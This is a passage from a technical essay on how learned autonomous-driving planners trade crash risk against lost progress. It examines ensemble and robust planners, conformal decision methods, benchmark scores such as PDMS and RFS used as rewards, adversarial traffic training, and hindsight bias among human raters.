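Disagreement between networks, which the fear signal leaves out, is central to an older planner. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of imitation networks. Each network k assigns a plan y a probability q_k(y) of being what the expert driver would do. The planner can choose the plan with the best average score or the best worst score:

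max_y (1/K) Σ_k log q_k(y) or max_y min_k log q_k(y),

where K is the number of networks. Suppose three networks score cutting across a roundabout at −1, −1 and −10, and following the curve at −5 each. Cutting across has the better average (−4 against −5), but following the curve has the better worst score (−5 against −10).

Filos and colleagues trained the networks in one simulated CARLA town without hills or roundabouts, then tested them on unfamiliar roads. The table gives the share of drives that reached the destination without an infraction.

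| How the planner scores a plan | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Most favourable network | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of the networks | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
| Least favourable network | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Both cautious rules beat a single network on every kind of road. Worst-case scoring did slightly better on turns and roundabouts, and averaging did better on hills, but these differences are within the reported standard errors. With worst-case scoring, one badly trained network can cause a good plan to be rejected, and Filos and colleagues suggest CVaR as a softer alternative.

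Neither rule guarantees a chosen level of safety, because the scores measure how closely a plan resembles expert driving and give no probability of harm to compare with a target. Even the better rule failed on more than half of the roundabout drives. Filos and colleagues therefore added a version that prompts a human driver to take over when the networks disagree too much. The developer uses validation data to set the disagreement threshold so that the system misses a chosen share of dangerous scenes, but it may miss a larger share when scenes differ from those in the data.

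Ham and Ahn (2025), in *DRO-EDL-MPC*, do obtain a guarantee for individual scenes, at the price of a stronger assumption. Their planner is distributionally robust, which means that it prepares for the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones. A perception network outputs ranges for the average position of an obstacle and for the spread around it. Along each axis, the planner then enlarges the obstacle by

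h = (μ_max − μ_min)/2 + 1.755σ_max.

Here μ_min and μ_max are the ends of the range for the average position, and σ_max is the largest plausible spread. The factor 1.755 is the average of the worst tenth of a standard normal distribution, which is CVaR at α = 0.1. If the network places a familiar car's average position within 0.2 metres either way, with a spread of up to 0.3 metres, the margin is 0.73 metres. For an unfamiliar vehicle, with a range of 1.5 metres either way and a spread of up to 1 metre, the margin is 3.3 metres.

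If the true distribution is in the set, safety circles around the car and the obstacle have at most a 10% chance of overlapping at each planned step, in rare scenes as well as ordinary ones. But the set comes from the perception network itself, and Ham and Ahn size it to contain at least 90% of the probability that the network assigns. If the network is overconfident, the set is too small and the guarantee no longer applies. A 10% chance of overlap is also far above any crash rate a developer would choose for the road, although the circles are larger than the vehicles.

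In CARLA, Ham and Ahn ran each method 100 times past a stationary car with a familiar sensor set-up, and 100 times past a motorcycle with the lidar at a different height. The perception network had trained only on cars. Distance in the table is the average closest approach to the obstacle's estimated centre in successful runs.

| Method | Familiar: finished | Familiar: collided | Familiar: distance | Unfamiliar: finished | Unfamiliar: collided | Unfamiliar: distance |
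|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single position estimate | 100% | 0% | 2.6 m | 0% | 100% | None finished |
| CVaR | 93% | 0% | 5.5 m | 72% | 28% | 6.8 m |
| Robust, set of fixed size | 29% | 0% | 7.7 m | 65% | 2% | 11.4 m |
| Robust, set sized by uncertainty | 100% | 0% | 5.0 m | 95% | 2% | 8.0 m |

The fixed-size set avoided every collision in the familiar scene but left 71 of 100 runs unfinished. Ham and Ahn attribute this to excess caution and an approximation that left the planner without a feasible path. The method that adapts its margin finished every familiar run and nearly every unfamiliar one. It succeeded because the network assigned high uncertainty to its poor estimates for the motorcycle, but the tests included only one kind of unfamiliar obstacle, too few to show how often that will happen. The obstacles also never moved, so the tests don't cover traffic that might yield.

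### Guarantees about averages

A developer can also check a network's estimates against outcomes, as in the calibration test for turns across traffic. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) use recent camera images to predict the chance that a car will be safe a set number of frames later. They sort held-out predictions into bins of equal size and repeatedly draw random samples from each bin. For each sample, they measure the gap between the average predicted chance and the fraction of cases that turned out safe. With 99 samples and a confidence level of 95%, the bin's error margin is the 95th-smallest gap.

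The margin applies to the average within a bin, not to each prediction. Suppose a bin holds 1,000 scenes, each with a predicted 0.97 chance of staying safe. The true chance is 0.98 in 990 ordinary scenes and 0.2 in ten scenes with a hidden hazard. The true average is 0.972, so the bin looks almost perfectly calibrated, even though the predictions for the hazardous scenes are too high by 0.77.

The guarantee also assumes that new drives are independent and come from the same distribution as the calibration drives. Mao and colleagues expect unfamiliar drives to produce less certain predictions and wider intervals. But each bin's margin is fixed in advance, so a confident but wrong prediction gets the same margin as the others in its bin. They adjust the predictor to unfamiliar images by training it to give consistent, confident answers for altered copies of the same image. This kept accuracy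 high in tests with a racing car, a pole-balancing cart and small physical race cars. But the adjustment doesn't use the actual outcomes, so it could make a mistaken prediction more confident.

A calibrated prediction affects the driving only once the developer decides how low the chance of staying safe must fall before the car slows down. Because the prediction and this threshold are separate, the developer can correct the estimates without changing the weight given to danger.

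Conformal Decision Theory works the other way round, adjusting the car's behaviour from its observed losses without checking the predictions behind it. Lekeufack and colleagues give the planner a setting b, where a higher value means bolder behaviour. After each step, the software observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the setting:

b ← b + η(ε − ℓ),

where ε is the target average loss and η is a step size. Suppose a near miss counts as 1, everything else counts as 0, ε is 0.01 and η is 1. Each uneventful step raises b by 0.01, and a near miss lowers it by 0.99. The setting therefore returns to where it was if there is one near miss in every 100 steps. This resembles the update of λ in constrained RL, except that the adjustment continues while the car is driving.

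After T steps, the average loss is at most

ε + ((b₁ − b_safe)/η + K)/T,

where b₁ is the starting value. The bound holds for any sequence of events, including one that an adversary chooses, so it doesn't need accurate predictions or traffic that resembles the past. It does need a safe setting b_safe: if b stays at or below that value for K steps, the average loss over those steps must not exceed ε. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) uses the same condition for several agents that each control themselves.

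Lekeufack and colleagues say that such a setting may not exist and that finding one takes knowledge of the task. Stopping a car may not qualify, because another driver can hit it. In their simulation, pedestrians sometimes walked into a stopped robot.

The bound covers only the long-run average. In the example, if b₁ is 5 above b_safe and K is 20, the bound allows 25 near misses beyond those the target rate permits, and the average is guaranteed to be within 10% of the target only after 25,000 steps. Long uneventful periods also raise b, by 100 after 10,000 steps without a near miss, so the car may be driving least cautiously when it meets a hidden cyclist. A developer could cap b without losing the bound, but would have to choose the cap by some other method.

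Meeting a target for average distance does not guarantee that a robot avoids collisions. In the pedestrian simulation, Lekeufack and colleagues set a target average of 2 metres from the nearest person. With a small step size, the robot averaged 3.3 metres and still hit someone. With larger step sizes, it crossed in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. A rival method that enlarged the predicted region around each pedestrian took 25 to 27 seconds and collided at every setting. After a wrong prediction about a pedestrian, the enlarged regions often blocked the robot's path even when that pedestrian was far away. All the runs used one recorded scene with the same start and goal.

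The method did better in a simulated factory, where a robot had to keep failed grasps below 5% while a conveyor belt ran as fast as possible. It held the failure rate at the target and matched a controller that knew the true failure rates in advance. The method could learn from failed grasps because they happen often and do little damage, but road crashes are too rare and harmful to learn from in this way.

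A second version of the method chooses the setting before deployment. It takes the boldest setting whose average loss over n calibration drives is at most ε − (1 − ε)/n. The expected loss on the next drive is then at most ε, provided that the drives are exchangeable (their order carries no information) and that bolder behaviour never reduces the loss. The second condition fails if hesitation causes rear-end crashes. For a target of one crash in 50,000 drives, no setting can qualify until the developer has at least 49,999 calibration drives, even if none ends in a crash. The developer also has to know how each drive would have ended at other settings, which usually requires a simulator.

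## What does training on simulator scores do to a policy's caution?

Developers who fine-tune a driving policy by RL mostly do it in simulation, and many use as the reward the same benchmark scores that researchers use to compare finished policies. The policy then learns the trade-off between crashes and lost progress that the benchmark's designers chose.

### The exchange rate in PDMS

PDMS comes from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*. The policy receives one moment from a real recording and commits to a plan for the next four seconds. Software then moves the car along the plan while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

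PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

- NC (no collisions) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner could cover safely.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car, by holding its speed and heading, would at any point be too close in time to a collision, and 1 otherwise.
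- C (comfort) depends on whether acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

If the car waiting to turn across traffic stays where it is, it hits nothing and makes no progress, so it scores (0 + 5 + 2)/12 = 7/12, or about 0.58. A perfect turn scores 1 and a crash scores 0. If p is the probability of a crash, turning has an expected score of 1 − p, so a policy that maximises PDMS should turn whenever p is below 5/12, or about 42%. This calculation applies the indifference test of Knox and colleagues to one decision. For the threshold to be one crash in 50,000 such turns, a crash would have to score about −20,800 instead of 0.

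The same calculation works for plans that are only a little slow.

| Safe alternative | Its score | Crash probability worth accepting for an otherwise perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0.583 | 41.7% |
| Cover half the possible distance | 0.792 | 20.8% |
| Cover 87.5% of the possible distance | 0.948 | 5.2% |

The last row is the average progress of the human drivers in the test recordings. They caused no collisions but scored 94.8 out of 100, losing points almost entirely on progress. A policy that drove exactly like them could therefore raise its score by covering more ground in the same four seconds. A plan that makes full progress but has a dangerously short time to collision scores 7/12, the same as a plan that doesn't move.

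These figures simplify the scoring by assuming that the stationary car gets full marks for time to collision and comfort, which a car braking hard from speed might not. Low progress doesn't count against a plan where the rule-based planner could cover less than 5 metres, so waiting in a queue isn't penalised. Replayed traffic is also deterministic, so a given plan in a given scene either always crashes or never does. The probability comes from the policy's inability to tell similar scenes apart. As with the reward functions that Knox and colleagues studied, the threshold is only an upper limit on acceptable risk.

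The weights of 5, 5 and 2 come from a rule-based planner and a 2023 planning competition. Dauner and colleagues defend them by showing that equal weights don't change the order of the top three entries in their own competition. That is a reasonable test for a ranking, but it doesn't show that a policy trained on the score would take an acceptable amount of risk.

The choice of scenes matters too. To make the benchmark harder, the researchers removed scenes in which a car could score above 0.8 by holding its speed and heading. A stopped car does this by staying stopped, and the filter removed many scenes in which the car stood still. Policies trained on the remaining scenes get less practice in situations where waiting is right.

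The original score also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. An extended version, EPDMS, multiplies the score by two more terms, for traffic lights and for driving in the correct direction, and adds measures of lane keeping and comfort. Progress's share of the weighted average then falls from 5/12 to 5/16. A stationary car with full marks for everything else scores 11/16, and the acceptable crash probability falls to 31%, still thousands of times the target of one in 50,000.

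### A reward for safety alone

An early large-scale experiment left progress out of the reward altogether. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained policies at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. Their reward was zero as long as the car stayed at least 1 metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road, and negative when it came closer. They expected imitation to supply the rest of normal driving, so the policy maximised

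E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)],

where R is the safety reward and the second term is the log-probability that the policy π assigns to what the human driver did. The weight λ sets the balance between the two.

A failure in the table is a ten-second drive in which the car collided or left the road. Progress is the distance covered over all scenes, relative to the human driver. Closed-loop imitation trains the policy to match human driving while it drives in the simulator.

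| Training | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, all scenes | 9.7% | 4.4% | 99% |
| RL, all scenes | 5.3% | 6.7% | 78% |
| RL and imitation, all scenes | 3.7% | 3.4% | 95% |
| RL and imitation, hardest 10% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |
| RL and imitation, hardest 1% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 75% |
| Closed-loop imitation, hardest 10% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |

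A car trained only on the safety reward covered less than four-fifths of the human's distance and still failed more often across all scenes than one trained only by imitation. Combining the reward with imitation worked best in the hardest scenes, but across all scenes, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often and lost much less progress than the combination.

The combined policy also made less progress when its training scenes were harder. A policy that trains mostly on dangerous scenes may learn safety margins that suit them and keep those margins on quiet streets, where the reward doesn't discourage them. The trend toward less progress is uncertain, though, because progress varied widely between training runs, by about 9 percentage points for the policy trained on all scenes and 17 for the one trained on the hardest 1%.

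Lu and colleagues then added a reward for progress. A small reward produced much more progress with little loss of safety, while a large one made performance worse. The policy's original excessive caution therefore came at least partly from the reward weights, since the small reward reduced it without changing what the policy could perceive or predict.

### Progress first or safety first

Many recent planners train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL method from work on language models. For each scene, the policy generates a group of plans and the simulator scores them. A plan with reward R then gets the advantage

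A = (R − group average) / (group standard deviation).

Training makes plans with positive advantages more likely and plans with negative advantages less likely. The usual penalty for moving away from a reference policy uses the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of plans has moved.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how large the score differences within a group are. Suppose that in a group of eight plans, all safe and comfortable, four cover 80% of the possible distance and four cover 90%. They score 0.917 and 0.958, and their advantages are −1 and +1. In another scene, four plans crash and score 0 while four are perfect and score 1. Their advantages are also −1 and +1. A difference of ten percentage points in progress therefore gets the same weight in training as the difference between a crash and a perfect drive. Most scenes contain no crash,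 so training could favour boldness more than the PDMS weights imply.

*Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares different orders of training for AutoDrive-P3, a planner built on a vision-language model. After imitation learning, the planner had a PDMS of 87.8 and a progress score of 81.7. The "Run" stage uses the whole PDMS as the planning reward, which the researchers treat as a reward for progress because progress is the part that improves most easily. The "Walk" stage instead uses a safety reward, which is zero if the plan causes a collision with a road user or leaves the road. Otherwise, the reward is the sum of the collision score, the road score and a term for finishing near the human driver's endpoint.

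| Training after imitation | Collisions (NC) | Road (DAC) | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run only | 94.8 | 95.1 | 84.8 | 88.8 | 85.7 |
| Walk only | 99.1 | 97.7 | 97.3 | 81.5 | 89.7 |
| Both together | 98.0 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Walk, then Run | 98.9 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 83.7 | 90.2 |
| Run, then Walk | 98.6 | 97.3 | 95.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 |
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |

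Training on PDMS alone lowered PDMS by 2.1 points. The weights can't fully explain this, because a policy that maximised the score would not end up below its starting point. According to Ye and colleagues, the policy first learned to drive further, which led to more collisions and road departures, and it began to get safer only after progress had levelled off. By then it was searching for the safest plans within an aggressive style of driving. Dividing by the standard deviation may also have contributed, but the researchers didn't test that.

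The safety reward left the policy about as timid as it was after imitation training, partly because the reward's endpoint term is loose. A plan gets full marks if it finishes within 20 metres of where the human finished, and loses 0.2 for every further 10 metres. If the human covered 15 metres in four seconds, a plan to stand still earns as much as a plan to follow. Sampling also limits what the policy can learn. If one in 20 of the timid policy's plans is both safe and quick, only about a third of groups of eight will contain such a plan, and the policy can't learn to prefer it from the other groups.

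The first stage makes quick plans common before the second stage removes the unsafe ones. The penalty for moving away from the reference policy now limits the loss of progress, because the reference is the bold policy from the first stage. Ye and colleagues show that if the KL divergence is at most κ, average progress can't fall by more than √(κ/2). The probability of a given failure can't fall by more than that either, so the penalty also limits safety improvements. With κ = 0.02, the limit is ten percentage points, which is wider than the range of progress scores in the table, so the argument explains the direction of the result better than its size.

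Whether the staged policy is better calibrated depends on the target. It scored 7.4 points higher on progress than the policy given only safety training, but it fell 1.4 points short of a perfect collision score, compared with 0.9 for the safety-only policy. In 12,000 test scenes, that difference would mean about 60 more collisions with road users. The staged policy still has the higher PDMS because the metric gives progress so much weight. A developer who started from a target crash rate might well choose the slower, safety-only policy.

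The staged policy also drove slightly further than the human drivers, with a progress score of 88.9 compared with their average of 87.5. When the researchers added time to collision to the safety reward, progress fell to 86.9 and PDMS fell from 91.8 to 91.2, and they concluded that the term made the policy too conservative. But 86.9 is closer to the human average, so the version they rejected may have the better pace by the standard of a competent human driver. On the extended benchmark, the staged policy exceeds human progress by more, scoring 92.8 compared with 87.4.

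Training a second planner, ReCogDrive, in the staged order instead of its original way raised the collision score from 98.1 to 98.6, lowered progress from 86.5 to 85.9, and raised PDMS only from 90.6 to 91.0. Dauner and colleagues found that another planner's PDMS had a standard deviation of 0.56 across training runs that differed only in random seed, so a gain of 0.4 could be chance. The evidence that order matters comes mainly from AutoDrive-P3, where the best and worst schedules are six points apart.

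### Training against adversarial traffic

A developer can also make the traffic harder without changing the reward. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, in which a second network, the attacker, controls another vehicle and learns to lower the driving policy's return. The attacker proposes several paths for its vehicle, and software estimates the return J that the driving policy would get against each. The attacker then picks a path with probability proportional to exp(−J/τ). A path that lowers the return by 0.1 more than another is 2.7 times as likely to be picked at τ = 0.1, but only slightly more likely at τ = 5.

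The attacker improves by preference learning, using preferences from software rather than people. The software compares two paths and labels as better the one that gives the driving policy the lower estimated return. The driving policy then trains against the improved attacker, and training keeps alternating between the two.

Earlier attacks were designed only to cause collisions, so a driving policy could defeat them by driving too cautiously. ADV-0's attacker gains from anything that lowers the policy's return, including lost progress. Some of its attacks made the car stall at a junction without any collision. In principle, training against such attacks discourages both excess risk and excess caution.

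The experiments used scenes from Waymo recordings in the simulator MetaDrive. The table gives averages over six RL algorithms.

| Training traffic | Recorded traffic: crashed | Recorded traffic: route completed | ADV-0 attacks: crashed | ADV-0 attacks: route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 69.2% | 37.4% | 62.2% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 74.2% | 28.9% | 69.5% |

The policies trained against ADV-0 crashed less and completed more of their routes, even in ordinary recorded traffic, so they evidently did not become safer by staying still. As in the OPTED tests, however, part of the extra distance may only mean that the car drove for longer before failing.

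Fine-tuning two existing planners gave a similar result. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and its route completion rose from 62.8% to 67.4%. SMART's crash rate fell from 39.6% to 30.5% and its route completion rose from 58.7% to 63.1%. The planners' trajectories showed that they now prioritized safety more, with some loss of efficiency, so some of the improvement came from greater caution.

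Frequent attacks in training could also make the policy underconfident, just as extra accident videos could make a world model underconfident. ADV-0 limits this by penalising the attacker for departing from a model of normal traffic. A very low τ, which always selects the worst attack, gave worse results than τ = 0.1.

The researchers also prove a lower bound on the return in real traffic:

J(real) ≥ J(adversarial) − (√2 γV / (1 − γ)) × √(average KL divergence),

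where V is the largest possible value of the return and the divergence measures how far the attacker has moved from normal traffic. With γ = 0.99 and a divergence of only 0.01, the second term is 14 times V. The bound then guarantees nothing, so the case for the method rests on its experiments.

The most relevant of these used dangerous scenes from the real recordings, with no added attacks. When other vehicles reacted to the car, policies trained on recorded traffic had a near miss in 90% of the scenes, compared with 63% for policies trained with ADV-0. These scenes test for excess risk but can't show whether the same policies brake needlessly on a quiet street.

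### Correcting the plan while the car drives

Some hesitation can be fixed without further training. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds an optimisation layer, CLRE, to a finished planner. CLRE starts from the planner's proposed path and searches for a better path for the next three seconds. The search balances closeness to the proposal, progress along the route and distance from other road users, among other terms. When the proposal makes little progress, CLRE reduces the weight on following it, so a stalled plan doesn't hold the car back.

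A separate test then rejects any candidate that would bring the car within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. If no candidate passes, the car follows the centre of its route at its current speed. A radar caps the speed so that the car can stop for an obstacle ahead. With 20 metres of clear road, the cap is about 10.5 metres per second.

On 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a set of closed-loop tests in CARLA, CLRE raised the VAD planner's average route completion from 55.7% to 71.5%. Collisions fell from 117 to 97, or from 8.2 to 5.6 per kilometre. On one route, VAD alone planned a zero-length path and braked until time ran out, but with CLRE it finished the route.

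The researchers then removed parts of the method and repeated the first 36 routes.

| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Routes finished | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.6 | 75.2% | 22 | 10 | 3.2 |
| Without the progress term | 53.1 | 57.6% | 15 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Without the clearance test | 58.3 | 74.4% | 20 | 17 | 5.4 |

The progress term affects how cautiously the policy drives. Adding it let the car finish seven more routes but led to eight more collisions, and the benchmark's driving score still rose by ten points. Outside a simulator, hardly anyone would accept more than one collision for each extra trip completed. Hu, Wang and colleagues warn against taking the low collision count as evidence of safe driving, because a stalled car may never reach the part of the route where a conflict would occur. Counting collisions per kilometre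 doesn't solve this problem, since the kilometres the car missed may have been the dangerous ones.

The clearance test gives a more clearly favourable result. With it, collisions fell from 17 to 10, while the distance driven changed by no more than 0.2%. Collisions fell because the test screened out plans that the search had accepted despite a predicted collision. With only 36 routes, the size of the effect is uncertain.

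The test is itself biased towards bold driving because it considers only the most likely movement of each road user. If a cyclist has a 60% chance of going straight and a 40% chance of turning, a path that would hit the cyclist if they turned can still pass. When the researchers required clearance from every movement with a probability of at least 10%, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, an example of the freezing robot problem. They kept the test that considers only the most likely movement.

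The same settings also affected other planners differently. On 11 routes, CLRE raised the UniAD planner's route completion slightly, from 59% to 61%, and reduced its collisions from 17 to 9. It lowered DriveTransformer's route completion from 85% to 71% and reduced its collisions from 20 to 5. A fixed set of weights therefore made a stalling planner bolder and apparently made an aggressive one more cautious. Eleven routes are too few to show how cautious the weights would make a new planner.

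### How simulated traffic responds to hesitation

Training in a simulator can discourage a policy from hesitating only if the simulator penalizes hesitation. That penalty varies a great deal between kinds of test.

| Kind of test | What other road users do | Cost of a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop, distance from the human's path | Nothing happens after the plan | Distance from where the human went |
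| Non-reactive, one plan (NAVSIM) | Repeat four seconds of a recording | Up to 5/12 of the score |
| Closed-loop with replayed traffic (Waymo's experiment) | Repeat ten seconds of a recording | Lost progress, and a collision if a recorded vehicle runs into the car |
| Closed-loop with reactive traffic | Adjust to the car | Lost progress, and sometimes a collision |

Replayed traffic can make hesitation look more dangerous than it is. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a car trained only by RL slowed down at a junction and the vehicle behind hit it, because that vehicle was replaying a recording in which the road ahead had been clear. A real driver would probably have braked. Of 40 classified failures of the combined policy, 15 were collisions in which a replayed vehicle hit a car that had departed from the recording. Closed-loop imitation, which stays closer to human driving, had 6 such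 collisions out of 40 failures.

NAVSIM has the opposite problem. It doesn't count some rear-end collisions as the car's fault, so a policy can brake sharply in front of a lorry without being penalised if the lorry hits it. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that the scene behind the car therefore matters little in the benchmark. They suspect this is one reason a planner with only front-facing cameras scored almost as well as planners with a view all round.

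Four seconds is also too short to show some consequences of waiting. A car that lets a safe gap pass may face denser traffic half a minute later, and drivers behind it may start to overtake. *BLUE* (2026), which uses NAVSIM alongside three CARLA benchmarks, notes that NAVSIM's non-reactive test captures neither long-term interaction nor compounding errors.

The simplest reactive traffic follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a vehicle's speed from the gap to the vehicle in front. These simulated drivers avoid the false collisions of replayed traffic because they brake behind a hesitant car, then wait until it moves. But they never sound the horn, swerve round the car or cut in front of it, so a policy trained among them would never meet the aggressive driving around timid cars that a respondent to the British consultation warned of.

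Dauner and colleagues tested how much the type of traffic matters for rankings. They ran 151 planners through 15-second closed-loop drives and measured how well the results correlated with PDMS. Replacing replayed vehicles with reactive ones hardly changed the correlation, so PDMS can be a fair guide to which planner is better. But the correlation doesn't show how cautious a planner should be, because every planner could be too hesitant without changing the ranking.

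A policy's measured safety margins can change considerably depending on whether other vehicles react to it. In the dangerous scenes from the ADV-0 experiments, the shortest time to collision for the ADV-0 policies averaged 1.5 seconds in replayed traffic and 1.0 second in reactive traffic. Policies from all four training methods compared had smaller margins in reactive traffic. A developer who set a policy's caution in one kind of traffic would have to set it again for the other.

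Learned traffic models, which predict how people would respond, might eventually close the gap. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) tests how such models behave when the automated car departs from the recording, and describes existing tests of this ability as insufficient. The further the car departs, the less the situation resembles the traffic model's training data. Needless stops are probably a hard case, because human drivers seldom stop for no reason, so the recordings will contain few examples of how others react.

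PDMS and Waymo's safety reward also leave out the time other drivers lose. A developer could add up that time in a reactive simulator and subtract it from the reward. The total would depend on how long the simulated drivers wait before trying to pass, and developers would need recordings of people stuck behind hesitant cars to make that wait realistic.

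## Do the people who give feedback judge driving risk accurately?

Human raters can penalise a needless stop even when no simulated driver reacts to it. But their ratings help calibrate a policy only if the raters judge danger accurately and weigh it against delay as the developer intends.

### How Waymo's raters score a plan

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recorded driving segments that Waymo selected for rare situations, such as debris on the road or a cyclist losing control, which make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. For each segment, a rater picks the critical moment, when the event is visible and the recorded car has just begun to respond. A model generates up to 64 possible paths from that moment, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually fewer than 12. The rater chooses three five-second paths, at least one of which must be appropriate driving,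 and scores each from 0 to 10.

Every path starts with 10 points. The rater deducts 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, which includes hesitation and overreaction to distant road users. The deductions add up, and the rater may deduct more if a path has several faults, to reflect their combined severity.

Under the basic rule, a path with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and makes inefficient progress. Near misses and collisions both count as safety faults, so the rule alone doesn't separate them. Raters probably deduct more for a collision. A collision will often also involve a late reaction, which lowers the score to 6 and allows a discretionary deduction. Xu and colleagues also treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, which would make little sense if a path that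 hit someone could score 8. But each rater decides how large the extra deduction is.

*DriveCritic* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2025) criticises these ratings because, without a public rubric, the difference between a 7 and an 8 is unclear. The deductions that Xu and colleagues describe partly answer this criticism, but a 6 can still mean either two serious faults or one serious fault and two minor ones. A developer who sees only the total can't tell whether the path was dangerous or partly just slow.

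### From three ratings to one score

The Rater Feedback Score (RFS) compares a policy's plan with the three rated paths at 3 and 5 seconds. At each time it measures the error along the direction of travel, Δ_long, and the error to the side, Δ_lat, and divides each by a tolerance, τ. For a path that the rater scored s, the plan gets

s × 0.1^max(max(Δ_long/τ_long, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0).

The plan keeps the full score if both errors are within tolerance. Otherwise, it loses 90% of its remaining score each time the larger ratio of error to tolerance grows by 1. RFS takes the best score among the three paths at each of the two times, averages the two scores, and raises any average below 4 to 4.

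If the rated path starts at 11 metres per second or faster, the tolerance along the road is 4 metres at 3 seconds and 7.2 metres at 5 seconds. At 3 seconds, a plan that is 5 metres along the road from a path rated 10 gets 10 × 0.1^(5/4 − 1), or about 5.6. If the plan is back within tolerance at 5 seconds, its final score is 7.8.

The formula gives the same score to a plan 5 metres ahead of the top-rated path and a plan 5 metres behind it. Both get 5.6 at 3 seconds, even if the first takes the car into a junction and the second stops it short. Their scores can differ only if the rater also scored another path. If the rater gave an 8 to a slower path 7 metres behind the top-rated one, the plan 5 metres behind would be within 2 metres of that slower path and get 8, while the plan 5 metres ahead would stay at 5.6. If the path rated 8 were a faster one, it would raise the bolder plan's score instead.

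The choice of paths matters even more when the car starts from rest, because the tolerances are then half as large. If the best path accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, it covers 4.5 metres in 3 seconds and 12.5 metres in 5 seconds. A plan to stay still falls far outside the tolerances of 2 and 3.6 metres at those times, so it gets the minimum score of 4. If the rater had included waiting among the three paths and deducted a point for inefficiency, the same plan would get 9.

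The minimum score also limits how much RFS can penalise danger. A plan that follows a path rated 0 still gets 4, only 6 points less than a perfect plan. Suppose a safe but slightly hesitant plan scores 9, while a bolder plan scores 10 if it succeeds and 4 if it crashes. The bolder plan has the higher expected score whenever its crash probability is below 1/6, about 17%. If the rater deducts only the basic 2 points for the crash, the threshold rises to 50%. Some developers use RFS as a training reward, and as with PDMS, a policy that maximised it could accept far more danger than any developer would choose for the road.

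Xu and colleagues checked RFS on versions of a model that they expected to get steadily better. The score rose from 7.14 to 7.22 with training on rare scenes, to 7.30 with more cameras, and to 7.39 when the model sampled several plans. This matches the expected ranking but doesn't show that a higher score means fewer crashes. Seo and Joa (2026) report in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* that the best published score on the benchmark's hidden test set is 8.135. That score is an average over eleven scene categories, so it could hide poor driving in one of them.

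### Knowing what happened next

Waymo's raters can skip ahead in the recording to see how each path would have fit with what other road users actually did. This helps them spot conflicts they might otherwise miss, but it also gives them information that no driver had at the critical moment.

Suppose a child is standing at the kerb in 20 scenes and runs out in one of them. A rater who doesn't know the outcome might score slowing down 10 in every scene and carrying on 8, because it is a safety fault. A rater who knows the outcome may call the braking unnecessary in the 19 scenes where the child stayed put, and score it 9 there and carrying on 10. Slowing down then averages 9.05 and carrying on averages 9.9, or 9.7 if the rater scores the collision 4 instead of 8, so the ratings favour carrying on.

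Scoring by outcomes can work, as it does for RL rewards, because the average over many scenes reflects the true odds. But the deductions have to be in the right proportion. In this example, slowing down would score higher on average only if the deduction for a collision were more than 19 points, which is impossible on a ten-point scale. The selection of scenes may instead favour slowing down, since Waymo looked for critical events, where danger probably materialises more often than on ordinary roads. All this is inferred from the rating procedure, not measured in Waymo's raters.

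Hindsight bias is well documented outside driving. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. Only 24% of those who didn't know the outcome favoured it, compared with 56.9% of those who knew that a flood had followed. Instructions intended to remove the bias did not help. In an experiment described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people rated an outcome 61% likely on average when they answered with hindsight and 50% when they answered as if they did not know it. Those who had first answered with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59% to 49% when asked to set that knowledge aside. Instructions to raters might therefore help, but a developer would have to test them.

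Hiding the future from raters would not guarantee accurate judgements either. *The Propensity Effect* compared computer animations of traffic accidents with text descriptions and found that hindsight bias could reverse, but only with animations and only when people made their predictions close to the outcome. A rater who watches a clip that stops just before two converging vehicles meet may therefore think a crash more likely than someone who knows that it happened. A developer could measure hindsight bias and its reversal by showing the same scenes to separate groups of raters, with and without the future, and stopping the clips at different times.

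### How riders want to be driven

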